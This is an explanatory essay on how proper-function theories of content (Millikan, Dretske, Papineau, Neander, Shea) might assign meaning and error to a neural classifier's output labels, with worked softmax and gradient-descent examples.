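# What a neural classifier's labels mean, according to proper-function theories of content

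## What is a classifier's label, and why is its meaning a problem?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts its inputs into a fixed set of classes. One classifier may return the label "cow" for a photograph, and another may return "high risk" for a loan applicant's records. People read these labels as claims about the animal or the applicant, and they call some of them mistaken. Proper-function theories of content, of which Ruth Millikan's is the best known, are theories in the philosophy of mind that explain what a thought or a signal is about by its history, roughly by the job for which evolution, learning or a maker produced it. Philosophers developed them to explain animal signals, perceptions and beliefs. A trained classifier also has a history, and whether that history gives its labels a meaning depends largely on how the classifier works.

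### How a classifier works

The classifiers in this report are neural networks. A neural network is in effect a long calculation. It combines a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, with many other numbers, called weights, to produce one score for each class. For example, a toy network in *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a four-pixel image scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog.

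Raw scores can be negative and add up to nothing in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If o_j is the score of class j, its probability is

p_j = exp(o_j) / (exp(o_1) + exp(o_2) + … + exp(o_q)),

where q is the number of classes. For the toy image the three exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The program picks the class with the highest probability, here chicken. (Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so a program that needs only the winner can skip it.)

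The weights come from training. In supervised training, each example pairs an input with a target, the class somebody recorded for it. A loss function measures how badly the network did on the example. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the target. If the target for the toy image is chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37; if it is dog, the loss is about 2.3. The training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly to lower it. With chicken as the target, this step pushes the chicken score up and the other two down, cat about twice as hard as dog, because the network gave cat about twice the probability. Training repeats such steps over thousands or millions of examples.

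A good result on the training examples proves little, since a large enough network can memorise them. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* points out that deep networks can fit even randomly assigned targets. Engineers therefore hold back test data and count how often the predicted class differs from the recorded one. The small clothing classifier in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation* gets about 83% of 10,000 held-back images right, and in one run it labelled 207 shirts as pullovers.

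In that sentence, "right" means only that the output agrees with the target. If someone recorded a shirt as a pullover by mistake, the answer "pullover" counts as right and "shirt" counts as wrong. Machine learning thus has an exact notion of error, but it is only a mismatch between an output and a recorded target. When the classifier is used on new photographs, there is usually no recorded target, yet people still want to say that it gets some of them wrong.

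### Three things called "label"

Suppose a company trains a network to tell whether a photograph contains a cow. It uses 10,000 training photographs. Half of them contain cows, and most of the cows stand on pasture. This cow classifier has three different things that engineers would call a label.

The output state is the pattern of activity in the network's last layer that counts as choosing one class. In the cow classifier, that pattern is the first of two scores being higher than the second. The class name is the word that people attach to the output state, in this case "cow". The target is the class that somebody recorded for a training photograph, and the loss function scores the output against it.

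Working code shows the gap between the output state and the class name. In PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, the sample program in *Models and pre-trained weights* applies softmax, finds the position of the highest probability, and then looks up that position in a separate list of category names. The numbering can depend on how the class names happen to be spelled. When engineers sort their training photographs into one folder per class, PyTorch puts the folder names in alphabetical order and numbers them. Cows would therefore get the first position if the folders were named "cow" and "no cow", but the second if a German team named them "kuh" and "keine kuh".

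Someone could open the list after training and swap the two names. The screen would then show "no cow" for a photograph of a cow and "cow" for an empty car park. The network's weights and its scores for every photograph would stay the same. So would the loss, because the program computes it from positions and doesn't use the names. Replacing "cow" with "tractor" would make no difference to any of these either. If the output state had a meaning before the swap, it still has that meaning, and the new list is wrong. But if the state has no meaning apart from the list, "cow" on the screen means what it does because people have agreed to use it that way, as they have with "%".

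Targets, unlike class names, affect the network's weights. Swapping the targets before training, so that every cow photograph has the code for "no cow", makes the training procedure push the weights the opposite way on every example, which produces a different network.

### Content and the possibility of error

A state's content, as philosophers use the term, is what the state is about, or what it represents as being so. Whether a state is correct depends on both its content and how things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a belief that today is sunny, whose truth depends on the weather and on the belief's being about sunshine. If the belief were instead that today is hot, the same weather might make it false. A state misrepresents when its content does not fit how things are, and many philosophers hold that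 a state cannot represent anything unless it could also misrepresent.

In one sense of "mean", smoke means fire and a child's spots mean measles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, this natural meaning cannot be false, because if there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well. Someone who complains that the cow classifier got a picture wrong is treating its label like that sentence, as something that can be false.

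Suppose the classifier receives a photograph of a brown horse at dusk and goes into the state people call "cow". If the state means that the picture contains a cow, the output is wrong, but if it means that the picture contains a cow or a dusky horse, the output is right. The photograph and every number in the network are the same in both cases, so what could settle which content the state has?

One answer, which fails in its simplest form, is that the state means whatever it correlates with or whatever causes it. Its appeal is that we can describe causes and correlations without already talking about meaning. In *Naturalizing Content*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian states the basic idea as a formula: a symbol expresses a property if it is a law that things with that property cause the symbol to occur. He then shows why the formula fails as it stands. Suppose a cow that looks like a horse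 triggers a mental symbol that means horse. We would like to call that a mistake, but the formula counts every property that can trigger the symbol as part of what it expresses, including being a cow. The symbol must then mean "cow or horse", which is true of the cow.

The same reasoning applies to the cow classifier. Dusky horses cause its "cow" state, so on the theory the state means "cow or dusky horse", which is true of the photograph. Any other apparent mistake can be explained away likewise. Let T be the set of all photographs that cause the state. If the state means that the photograph belongs to T, then it occurs only when what it means is true, and even a badly trained classifier can never raise a false alarm. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the either-or contents that result from the theory, and usually trace it to Jerry Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin style*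 (1984).

On a causal theory, misses stop counting as errors, just as false alarms do. Robert Cummins observes in *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor, that if some cats fail to trigger a symbol, a causal theory has reason to say that the symbol stands only for the cats that do trigger it. Likewise, if a cow on a beach failed to trigger a classifier's "cow" state, the classifier would not have made a mistake, because the state would not stand for cows of that kind.

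The state goes with cows far more reliably than with horses, but this does not show that it means "cow". Suppose it comes on for 480 cows and 20 horses. It then goes with cows 96% of the time, but it goes with "cow or such a horse" 100% of the time, so a rule that selects the best correlate selects the disjunction. The link to the horses is not weak either. According to *Covariance II*, any causal route becomes reliable once one describes the circumstances in enough detail, and some errors are systematic anyway, like those of a person who always mistakes shrews for mice. A trained network's errors are also repeatable, because the same photograph and the same weights give the same scores every time.

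Another repair is to count only what causes the state in good conditions, such as daylight and close range, where only a cow causes it. But the state might then mean "cow in daylight at close range", or it might mean "cow" in daylight and something else at dusk, a difficulty the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits to Fodor. The repair also needs some other way to decide which conditions are good, because defining them as the conditions in which the classifier is right assumes what needs explaining.

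Fodor's own later repair relies on how the causes of a state depend on one another, rather than on conditions or history. Horses set off the "cow" state only because cows do. Breaking the link from cows would also break the link from horses, but one could teach the network to tell horses apart without affecting its response to cows. The state means the cause on which the other causes depend. *Covariance II* raises what seems to be a serious objection. If one changes how the system responds to a certain look, both animals stop setting off the state, whichever link one meant to break. If one instead changes how one of the animals looks, that animal can stop setting off the state while the other still does. The dependence is one-sided only if one breaks the two links in different ways, and Cummins doubts that a theory which has to choose its cases like that still explains anything. No repair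 is generally accepted.

A classifier avoids one part of this problem. A person can think of a cow because of another thought or a question, with no cow present, and not be mistaken. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* distinguish the disjunction problem from the problem of false belief. Only the input photograph triggers the cow classifier's output state, so the two problems are nearly the same here.

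### Whose standard?

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, and the philosopher Steve Petersen brought this old difficulty to interpretability researchers, who try to find out what the states inside a neural network represent, in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. Wentworth says that these researchers mostly use correlational methods, such as looking for a pattern of activity that occurs if and only if horses are involved. Suppose a network has a pattern that means "horse", but the pattern sometimes also occurs when the network is shown a cow at night. The pattern will then appear to have a mixed meaning, such as "horse or cow at night", because a correlational search can't distinguish a mixed meaning from a plain one with some mistakes.

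Some readers of the dialogue saw no problem. One replied that, to predict what a network will do, it is enough to know when the pattern occurs and what it leads to, and the pattern need not have a single correct meaning. This seems right for prediction, but to count its classifier's errors, the company also needs a standard of correctness. Another reader proposed that further expectations supply the standard: taking a cow for a horse is a mistake if it leads one to expect a horse when the light goes on. That may work for a person, or for a network that goes on to predict something else. But the cow classifier's output state is the last step of its calculation, and any expectations that follow are those of the people who read the screen.

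Petersen's example is an image classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat. He says we can call this a misrepresentation only because we bring a "background standard" that the program ought to pick out real cats; the information in its weights fits the raccoon picture as well as it fits the cats. He compares this to a false statement in Wikipedia, which misrepresents only through its readers. Lancaster University's *Fodor*, a set of teaching notes, makes the same point about a computer circuit, which refers to a horse because a person interprets it that way. Philosophers wanted a stronger kind of misrepresentation, in which a state is wrong "by its own lights" without needing an interpreter.

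But the people who wanted cats picked out recorded their standard as a target for each photograph, and the training procedure adjusted the weights according to how far the outputs were from those targets. Wentworth and Petersen mention Millikan's proposal that a history of selection can set a standard, as it does for a heart, which is supposed to pump blood even when it has stopped. Can a network's training history also set a standard, so that the "cow" state would be wrong about the horse at dusk even if nobody were there to object?

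## How do proper-function theories derive meaning from history?

A heart that has stopped is still supposed to pump blood. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan explains this by what earlier hearts did. She meant the explanation to cover words, tools, customs and beliefs as well as organs. On her view meaning depends on functions, so an account of meaning has to start with them.

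### Copying and direct proper functions

The theory starts from copying. A photocopy resembles the original letter because of how it was made, so if the letter had read differently, the copy would have too. Millikan calls items a reproductively established family when they resemble one another in this way because they were copied from one another or from a common model. Uses of the word "green" form such a family, since speakers learn the word from other speakers. Millikan (1989, *In Defense of Proper Functions*) contrasts these uses with scratches that a glacier left on a rock and that happen to look like the word, which are not in the family however closely they resemble it. Hearts are not copied from one another, but the genes that build them are copies of earlier genes, so Millikan treats hearts as a higher-order family.

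Some members of such families have what she calls direct proper functions. Kiritani (2008), in *Naming and Normativity*, quotes the definition from the 1984 book. Take an item m, say a heart valve, from a family whose members share a character C, here a certain shape. The item has an effect F, here keeping blood flowing one way, as a direct proper function exactly when three conditions hold:

1. Some of m's ancestors did F.
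2. Partly because having C caused those ancestors to do F, C correlated with F across a set of things that included the ancestors and also included things without C.
3. That correlation helps to explain why m exists, either because it led directly to the copying that produced m or because it made the family spread.

Millikan says that having C correlates with doing F when a larger share of the things with C do F than of the things without it. Suppose blood flowed one way in 90 of 100 ancient animals with the valve and in 60 of 100 without it. Having the valve then correlates with one-way flow. If the animals with the valve left more descendants because of this correlation, keeping the blood flowing one way is a proper function of their descendants' valves.

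The definition needs the comparison with things that lack C. Clouds produce rain, rain fills lakes, and lakes feed later clouds, so the rain from past clouds helps to explain why there are clouds today. Nobody thinks that clouds are for raining, but Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, notes that the bare idea of an effect that keeps a lineage going fits every stage of any cycle. The comparison excludes rain because clouds have no competitors that they beat by raining. It also excludes side effects. A doctor who listens to a heart's thumping may save the patient, but thumping is no part of the reason why hearts spread.

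Robert Cummins, the critic of Fodor's theory, had proposed a simpler account in 1975, on which a part's function is whatever it does that contributes to some capacity of a larger system. In that sense, clouds do have a function in the water cycle. Millikan accepts this notion of function but thinks it leaves out purpose, because it gives a part only the functions that the part can perform. A can opener that can't open any can is still a can opener, and a diseased heart is still supposed to pump. Resemblance to working examples doesn't explain this, since a piece of driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar. For Millikan, the diseased heart is supposed to pump because, like healthy hearts, it descends from hearts that pumped.

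Several philosophers objected that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for without knowing anything about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is not describing what people have in mind when they talk about functions. She intends her definition to be like the statement that water is H2O, which is true even though people recognised water long before they knew any chemistry. This reply also answers most imaginary counterexamples, such as an exact duplicate of a person that forms by accident and whose heart, on her definition, has no function. But it means that she has to justify the definition by what it explains.

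Functions can also lapse. The ancestors of penguins flew with the limbs that became flippers, but flippers are no longer for flying. For this reason, some philosophers count only recent selection, and Millikan had suggested something similar herself. She thinks there are few sharp boundaries in nature here, and sees no point in deciding exactly how much an effect must have contributed, or for how long, before it counts as a function.

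### Normal conditions

A function can go mostly unperformed. The usual example is the sperm cell, whose function is to fertilise an egg, although hardly any sperm cells do. Sperm cells exist now because of the rare successes, and the three conditions don't require success to be common.

An explanation of how sperm cells succeeded, when they did, would mention the cell's tail, the way it swims, and the presence of an egg within reach. Millikan calls this a Normal explanation, and she calls the circumstances it has to mention Normal conditions. She capitalizes the word to show that it has nothing to do with averages. For example, an egg within reach is a Normal condition for a sperm cell, although nearly all sperm cells lack one.

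The 1984 book defines this more exactly, in a passage quoted in Kingsbury's *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*. The most direct Normal explanation is the least detailed one that shows, without gaps, how the function came to be performed. It starts from the item's structure and adds the laws of nature and conditions that were as uniform as possible across the past successes. For the heart's pumping, Kingsbury says, it would include the heart's structure, the circuit of blood vessels and the electrical impulses that stimulate the heart, but not where the impulses come from.

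This gives Millikan a way to pick out good conditions without defining them as the conditions in which a state is right. Causal theories of content needed such a way but lacked one. Millikan raises the same difficulty for anyone who explains purposes by an animal's present dispositions. A mouse is disposed to run from cats, but not under water, and not just after swallowing cyanide. The explanation can't be limited to conditions in which the mouse works properly, because working properly is what it is meant to explain. Average conditions don't help either. If someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, and the chief disposition of the remaining mouse "under normal conditions" would be to explode. The conditions of past successes avoid this problem because they don't depend on where mice are now.

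An item can therefore fail to perform its function either because it is broken or because something it needs is missing. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff gives the example of a coffee machine, which makes no coffee if it is broken or if nobody has put any coffee in, but malfunctions only in the first case. Similarly, a healthy sperm cell with no egg nearby can't fertilize one, but it isn't malfunctioning.

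### How something new can have a function

A theory of content must allow for beliefs that nobody has had before, but nothing new could have a function if functions required copying. Millikan answers with the example of a chameleon, whose skin can take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before. The new pattern still has the function of camouflage, which it derives from the inherited mechanism that produced it.

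If a chameleon walked onto a Persian carpet, it might turn red and blue in a pattern that no chameleon had ever shown. The pattern would have no direct proper function, because it would not be a copy of an earlier pattern. But the mechanism that arranges the pigments in the skin does have a direct proper function, a relational one, which is to make the skin match whatever the animal is sitting on. Millikan compares the mechanism to an adding machine, which always adds, though it may return 237 one time and 257,000 the next. Past mechanisms spread because they produced matches, whatever the colours.

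Given the carpet, the mechanism is supposed to turn the skin red and blue. Millikan calls this an adapted proper function, and it lasts only while the chameleon stays on the carpet. The pattern, in turn, is supposed to do whatever the mechanism normally achieves by producing such patterns, which is to hide the animal from predators. This is a derived proper function, and the pattern has it although no chameleon has met a carpet before. (Roloff cautions that real chameleons may change colour partly or mainly to signal to one another. If so, the example needs a different relation, but the reasoning stays the same.)

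Kingsbury also uses the chameleon to argue that a Normal condition need not hold every time an item succeeds. Suppose a bright green chameleon is sitting on a brown log, and a passer-by moves it to some grass. Its colour has helped it escape notice because it was so conspicuous on the log. The mechanism has fulfilled its function of hiding the animal, but not in the way that explains why the mechanism exists.

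If the mechanism goes wrong on the carpet and produces green stripes, Millikan says that the stripes still have the function of hiding the animal, as long as they came about in a way that approximates "in some undefined degree" to the Normal way. She needs this looseness because, as Roloff points out, if every belief had to come about in a fully Normal way, every belief would be true. But the 1984 definition does not specify how far production can depart from the Normal way before the product has no function at all.

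### Learned states and artefacts

Learning adds another layer to the same structure. Millikan's example is a sea otter pup, which learns from its mother what to eat. Its learning mechanism has the relational function of making the pup eat whatever its mother eats. If the mother eats sea urchins, the mechanism produces a state in the pup whose derived function is to make it collect and eat sea urchins. A pup whose mother eats abalone acquires a state with a different function, though both pups inherited the same mechanism. There can be more layers, since one mechanism may produce concepts and another may use them to produce beliefs. Roloff uses this structure to answer the objection that evolution cannot have equipped anyone to think about microwave ovens. Although selection never favoured thinking about ovens in particular, it may have favoured a mechanism that forms a concept of whatever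 the person has just come across.

The philosopher Justin Garson finds this roundabout and thinks learning could give functions directly. He favours a rival theory, the generalized selected effects theory, which doesn't require copying. According to *Functions and Populations* (2024), a trait's function is an activity that caused it, in the past, to persist or to reproduce better than others in a population. A brain connection that survives while its neighbours die away could then have its own function. Roloff replies that derived functions add nothing extra to the theory, because they only redescribe the relational functions of the mechanisms that do the producing. That seems right, but, as Roloff acknowledges, it doesn't refute the rival theory.

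The theories disagree, if at all, about cases like addiction. Nicotine releases dopamine without the rewards that usually release it, and so strengthens whatever brain connections led the person to smoke. Garson and Papineau say that these connections have acquired the function of making the person seek nicotine, and that the evolved learning system could not have given them that function. Roloff answers that the learning system did produce the connections in roughly the Normal way, so they do have derived functions. A theory that doesn't require copying may also make it easier to treat gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, as a source of functions.

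Artefacts can get functions by both of Millikan's routes. Toolmakers copy hammers from earlier hammers because the earlier ones drove in nails, so driving in nails is a hammer's direct proper function. A can opener built on a new principle is not copied from earlier ones, and it may not work, but it is still a can opener because its maker intended it to open cans. Millikan holds that an intention has its own proper function, which is to bring about what the person intends, and that things made to carry out the intention derive functions from it. The two routes can give one object different functions. When someone uses a screwdriver to open a tin of paint, its function from copying is to drive screws, while the person's intention temporarily gives it the function of lifting the lid.

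### From function to content

Having a function isn't enough to make something a sign. The chameleon's pattern has a function but no content. It isn't about the carpet, and it can't be true or false.

Kingsbury explains that a belief can't be about whatever it has the function of occurring along with, because functions are effects, and occurring along with rain is not an effect of a belief. Nor can a belief be about whatever has to be so for it to do its job, which is to help satisfy the believer's desires. Someone who wrongly expects rain may take an umbrella and be glad of it when a water pipe bursts, so the belief can do its job without rain. True beliefs don't guarantee success either, since someone tied to a railway track may correctly believe that a train is coming and still be unable to escape.

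Millikan's solution is to go back to the Normal explanation. She first requires every sign to have a mechanism that produces it and a mechanism that consumes it, or responds to it, which evolution or learning designed to work together. These may be two animals or two parts of one animal. She then looks at the occasions when the consumer's responses helped it, and others of its kind, to survive and spread, and asks how the signs had to correspond to the world for those responses to work. The content of a descriptive sign is the condition it had to correspond to. "Biosemantics" (1989) is her best-known short statement of this view.

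Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) use beavers as a simple example in their *Introduction* to *Millikan and Her Critics*. A beaver that notices a threat slaps the water with its tail, and the others dive to escape. The slap is supposed to get them to safety. It has done so in the past because there was danger when and where a beaver slapped, so the slap represents danger at that time and place. Slaps do not have to be reliable. If only one in five coincided with danger, the dives that saved lives might still outweigh the wasted ones, and the content would be the same.

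The honeybee's dance shows more clearly what kind of correspondence Millikan has in mind. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and runs in a straight line while waggling its body, and other workers then fly out to look for the nectar. The dancer is the producer and the workers are the consumers. The angle of the run depends on the direction of the nectar relative to the sun, and the length of the run depends on how far away the nectar is. With made-up round numbers, the mapping rule might be

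run at angle a from the vertical, lasting t seconds → nectar at angle a from the direction of the sun, t kilometres from the hive.

Under this rule, a 1.5-second run 40 degrees to the right of vertical corresponds to nectar 1.5 kilometres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun. If the run is rotated by 10 degrees, the corresponding location moves 10 degrees around the hive. The rule therefore covers a whole system of possible dances, including ones no bee has performed.

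Countless other rules would also pair dances with places, such as one that pairs each dance with a spot on the opposite side of the hive. To choose among these rules, Millikan asks how workers reached nectar on the past occasions that kept their kind going. They flew in the direction that the dance gave by the rule above and found nectar there. An explanation of their success has to include that correspondence but none of the others.

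Suppose that a bee with a damaged sense of direction dances at 40 degrees when the nectar lies at 90. The workers fly at 40 degrees and find nothing. The dance is false, because under the rule it means nectar at 40 degrees. On a simple causal theory, the dance could not be a mistake. For Millikan, one dance caused by nectar at 90 degrees does not change the rule, since it helped no bee find nectar. Even a summer of mostly wrong dances would leave the rule unchanged, at least until selection began to favour a different one.

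The theory must also explain why the dance doesn't mean that there is oxygen, which dancing and following require and which was present on every past success. Ryder and colleagues answer that the dance's angle and length vary with the nectar's location, but nothing about the dance varies with the oxygen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other defenders of Millikan answer that only conditions specific to the sign count, and oxygen is there whether or not any bee dances.

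The dance is also directive, like a command, because it is supposed to get workers to fly to a certain place. For Millikan, the content of a directive sign is what the sign is supposed to bring about. Simple signals like dances and tail slaps describe and direct at once, whereas people have beliefs for describing and desires for directing.

### Dretske, Papineau and Neander

Other philosophers accept that history fixes content but look to a different part of the history. Fred Dretske starts from indication, his version of the sense in which smoke means fire. A state indicates a condition if the condition holds and, given suitable background circumstances, the state guarantees it. Indication can't be false, but a state misrepresents when it has the function of indicating something and fails to do so. Typically a state gets this function when learning recruits it to control behaviour because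 of what it indicates. Dretske came to stress learning because of some ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them down towards the oxygen-free mud they need to reach. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is an error if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free mud, but not if they have the function of indicating magnetic north. In 1986 Dretske proposed that only a creature that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing definitely represents the thing itself. One objection is that this seems to deny definite contents to innate perceptions. Millikan's theory also doesn't need the guarantee, since in her beaver example the slap has to coincide with danger only often enough to be worth heeding.

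David Papineau starts from desires. The content of a desire is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it, and the content of a belief is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge because of a certain belief, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that is what would make the trip succeed. Since every action depends on several beliefs, in this case including beliefs about where the fridge is, Papineau applies the rule to whole sets of beliefs and works out the content of each by comparing the sets in which it occurs. Even if all the beliefs in a set are true, they don't quite guarantee success, since the person also needs gravity and air. For animals that may not have beliefs and desires, his later *Teleosemantics* (2016) is close to Millikan's theory. A vervet monkey's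 alarm call is true in the circumstances in which the monkeys that hear it respond in a way appropriate to their survival.

Karen Neander derives a representation's content from the function of the system that produces it. A sensory system can have the function of responding to red things by going into a certain state, and that state then represents red. Responding to something, in her sense, means doing something because of it. The system responds both to a red apple and to the red light that travels from the apple to the eye, so this function alone would not determine which of the two the state represents. Neander adds that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the apple, and not the other way round, so the state represents a feature of the apple. Her account covers only sensory states. Thoughts about tomorrow need another explanation because, as Millikan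 and others have pointed out, tomorrow never causes them.

### What the frog's signal means

Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things. When one passes, the frog's visual system (the producer) sends a signal, and the mechanism that catches prey (the consumer) shoots out the tongue. For Millikan, the signal means that there is frog food at a certain place, because any explanation of how snapping helped frogs survive has to include the fact that what they caught was food. For Neander, the signal means that there is something small, dark and moving, because the visual system responds to those features and cannot respond to how nourishing something is. The two theories therefore differ on which signals count as errors.

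| What sets off the signal | Millikan's content: frog food | Neander's content: something small, dark and moving |
|---|---|---|
| A live fly | correct | correct |
| A black bead on a moving thread | incorrect | correct |
| An experimenter's hand, in a frog with brain damage | incorrect | incorrect |
| A pale, motionless grub, because of a faulty nerve | correct | incorrect |

Neander argues that selection can favour only sensitivities that ancestors had, and no frog's eye was ever sensitive to nutrition. The contents she assigns also suit the science of vision, in which the brain first registers an object's visible features and only then any properties that aren't visible. She thinks Millikan's rule makes contents far too detailed. An infected fly or a nearby crow could kill the frog, so the past successes that mattered involved healthy flies and no crows. The rule therefore seems to imply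 that the signal means "uninfected food with no crow about".

Millikan replies that the frog's signal could mean this only if the visual system had the function of producing signals that corresponded to such a condition, and that the system receives no information about infections or crows. This seems a fair answer to the crow objection. But it again makes meaning depend on what the signal's producer is sensitive to, as Neander's theory does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether the reply fits Millikan's original account.

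The case of the grub favours Millikan, because the frog gets its meal even though the signal came about by accident. According to Ryder and colleagues, she uses accidental truths of this kind against theories like Neander's. Suppose someone concludes from bad evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and he happens to be there. The belief is true, and it serves the believer as well as if the evidence had been good. Millikan argues that since the consumer does equally well either way, selection favours producers for making true representations, however they do so. The argument is persuasive for beliefs, but it is less clear that it holds for sensory signals, because one may doubt that a nerve fault has made the frog see anything correctly.

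Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures called the kimu. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an inner state that red things set off. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory the state means something like "no snorf this way", even if no living kimu has seen a snorf or could recognise one. Pietroski notes that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk over to it. On Neander's theory the state means red. Millikan accepts the result for her own theory and asks how else a tortoise could represent something as food, since nobody can see nourishment.

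Both sides agree on the history of the frogs and of the kimu. They disagree about whether the producer's sensitivity or the consumer's success determines the content, and it is hard to see how any further discovery about the ancestors could settle that.

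## Does training give a network's outputs functions?

Every proper-function theory requires a history in which selection or learning favoured something. The frog's signal has such a history, because frogs that snapped at food left more descendants. A trained classifier's history consists of thousands of small adjustments to its weights, and it isn't obvious that any of them favoured one thing over another.

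### One training step by hand

The smallest neural classifier is a logistic unit, which has one input x, one weight w and one output p. The output is the probability that the unit gives to one of two classes, say "cow":

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−wx)).

Let x be 1 if a photograph shows a patch of hide and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w starts at 0. For the first training photograph, x is 1 and the target is "cow", which the program stores as 1. Since wx is 0, the output is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5, and the cross-entropy loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693.

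The program then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. For a logistic unit the gradient is (p − target) × x, which here is (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5. The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller loss. The program multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, a small number that the engineers chose in advance, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1,

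new w = 0 − 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.05.

When the unit gets the same photograph again, its output is about 0.512 and the loss is about 0.668. A second step would raise the weight to about 0.099, slightly less than double its value after the first step, because the error has shrunk. If the target had been "no cow", stored as 0, the first step would have taken the weight to −0.05.

In a large network, the training program adjusts millions of weights at once. It usually averages the gradient over many examples, so one example's effect on a weight can cancel another's. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes the result of learning as an adaptation to the dataset "on average".

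### Is a training step a kind of selection?

A program could instead find the weight by trial. It would make three units with weights of −0.05, 0 and 0.05, run each on the photograph, and get outputs of 0.488, 0.5 and 0.512. It would then delete the first two units and replace them with slightly altered copies of the third. This would be selection in the ordinary sense. The copies would exist because their ancestor's weight made it do better than the other two units, as Millikan's definition of a direct proper function requires.

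Gradient descent reaches the same weight without rival units. No unit with a weight of −0.05 ever existed, and no unit with a weight of 0.05 had produced an output before the program adopted that weight, so past success can't explain why the program adopted it. The program used a formula to calculate which direction of change would lower the loss, then replaced the old weight with the new one.

Millikan's definition requires that the success of ancestors with a certain character explain why the present item exists, as when animals inherit their hearts from ancestors whose hearts worked. In training, a network changes mostly in response to its errors. When the target is 1, an output of 0.99 gives a gradient of only −0.01, and an output of 0.01 gives one of −0.99, so the worst answers change the network most. The definition could be stretched to fit training in other respects. Each network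 in a training run is nearly a copy of the one before, since if a weight in the old network had been 1, the same weight in the new one would have been close to 1. The earlier networks also did worse, so they might stand in for the missing rivals.

Philosophers have nevertheless applied the analogy to large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects weights for lowering the loss, much as evolution selects traits for raising fitness, and that this gives the weights their function. They admit that mutations, unlike changes to weights, are random, but think this makes no difference, because in both cases an optimisation process creates a clear sense of a goal.

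They seem right that functions don't require random variation. Toolmakers don't improve hammers at random, yet hammers have functions on Millikan's theory. But their reply doesn't address the lack of competing configurations. They write that weight configurations that reduce error are more likely to be retained, yet within a training run the program replaces every configuration until the gradient vanishes or somebody stops it. Optimisation also isn't enough to create a function. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl, but being at the bottom isn't its function. Anyone who thinks that training creates functions has to explain why a weight has one when the marble doesn't.

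### Where networks do compete

Machine learning does involve selection of the ordinary kind, but mostly outside gradient descent. Engineers often train the same network several times with different seeds, which are numbers that determine the random starting weights and the order of the examples. They try different hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that gradient descent doesn't adjust. They also save checkpoints, or copies of the weights at successive stages of a run, so they can go back to the best one. In all these cases several networks actually exist, and the engineers test them on held-back data, keep one and discard the others.

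Suppose the company trains its cow classifier with five seeds. The best network gets 95% of the held-back photographs right, and the others get between 91% and 93%. The company copies the best network to a thousand farm cameras. The copies' ancestor classified photographs correctly, and the company copied it because its weights were correlated with more correct answers than its rivals' weights were. On Millikan's definition, classifying photographs correctly seems to be a direct proper function of the copies.

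But this function has little to do with how the network came to recognise cows. The five networks' average score is 92.6%, so the company gained about 2.4 points by choosing the best one. Half of the photographs contain cows, so a network that guessed would score about 50%, and gradient descent accounts for the rise from there to the nineties. If the company had trained and installed only the fifth network, its "cow" state would have no function of this kind, although every weight would be the same. It would be strange if the state's function depended on whether the company had also trained four worse networks. If the function comes from training itself, training must be able to provide it without competition between networks.

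### Functions from feedback

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea offers an account of functions that requires neither rivals nor copying. He starts from a formula that Larry Wright proposed in 1973: F is a function of a thing if the thing does F and is there because it does F. The formula covers learning as well as evolution, but it also counts some effects that are not functions. A small rock on a river bed may stay where it is because it holds a larger rock in place above it, and a leaking gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it.

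Shea therefore replaces the formula with a list. An output is a stabilised function of a system if one of three processes has systematically stabilised it:

1. Producing the output contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it.
2. Producing the output contributed, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it.
3. The system is an organism, and producing the output contributed directly to its staying alive.

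The learning condition is the one that could apply to a classifier. In Shea's example, a person in an experiment learns to press the F key when a certain image appears, because doing so earns points that the experimenter will exchange for money. The points explain why the person now has the habit, without reference to rival people or copied habits. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Shea's theory partly because it relaxes many of the evolutionary requirements of earlier theories.

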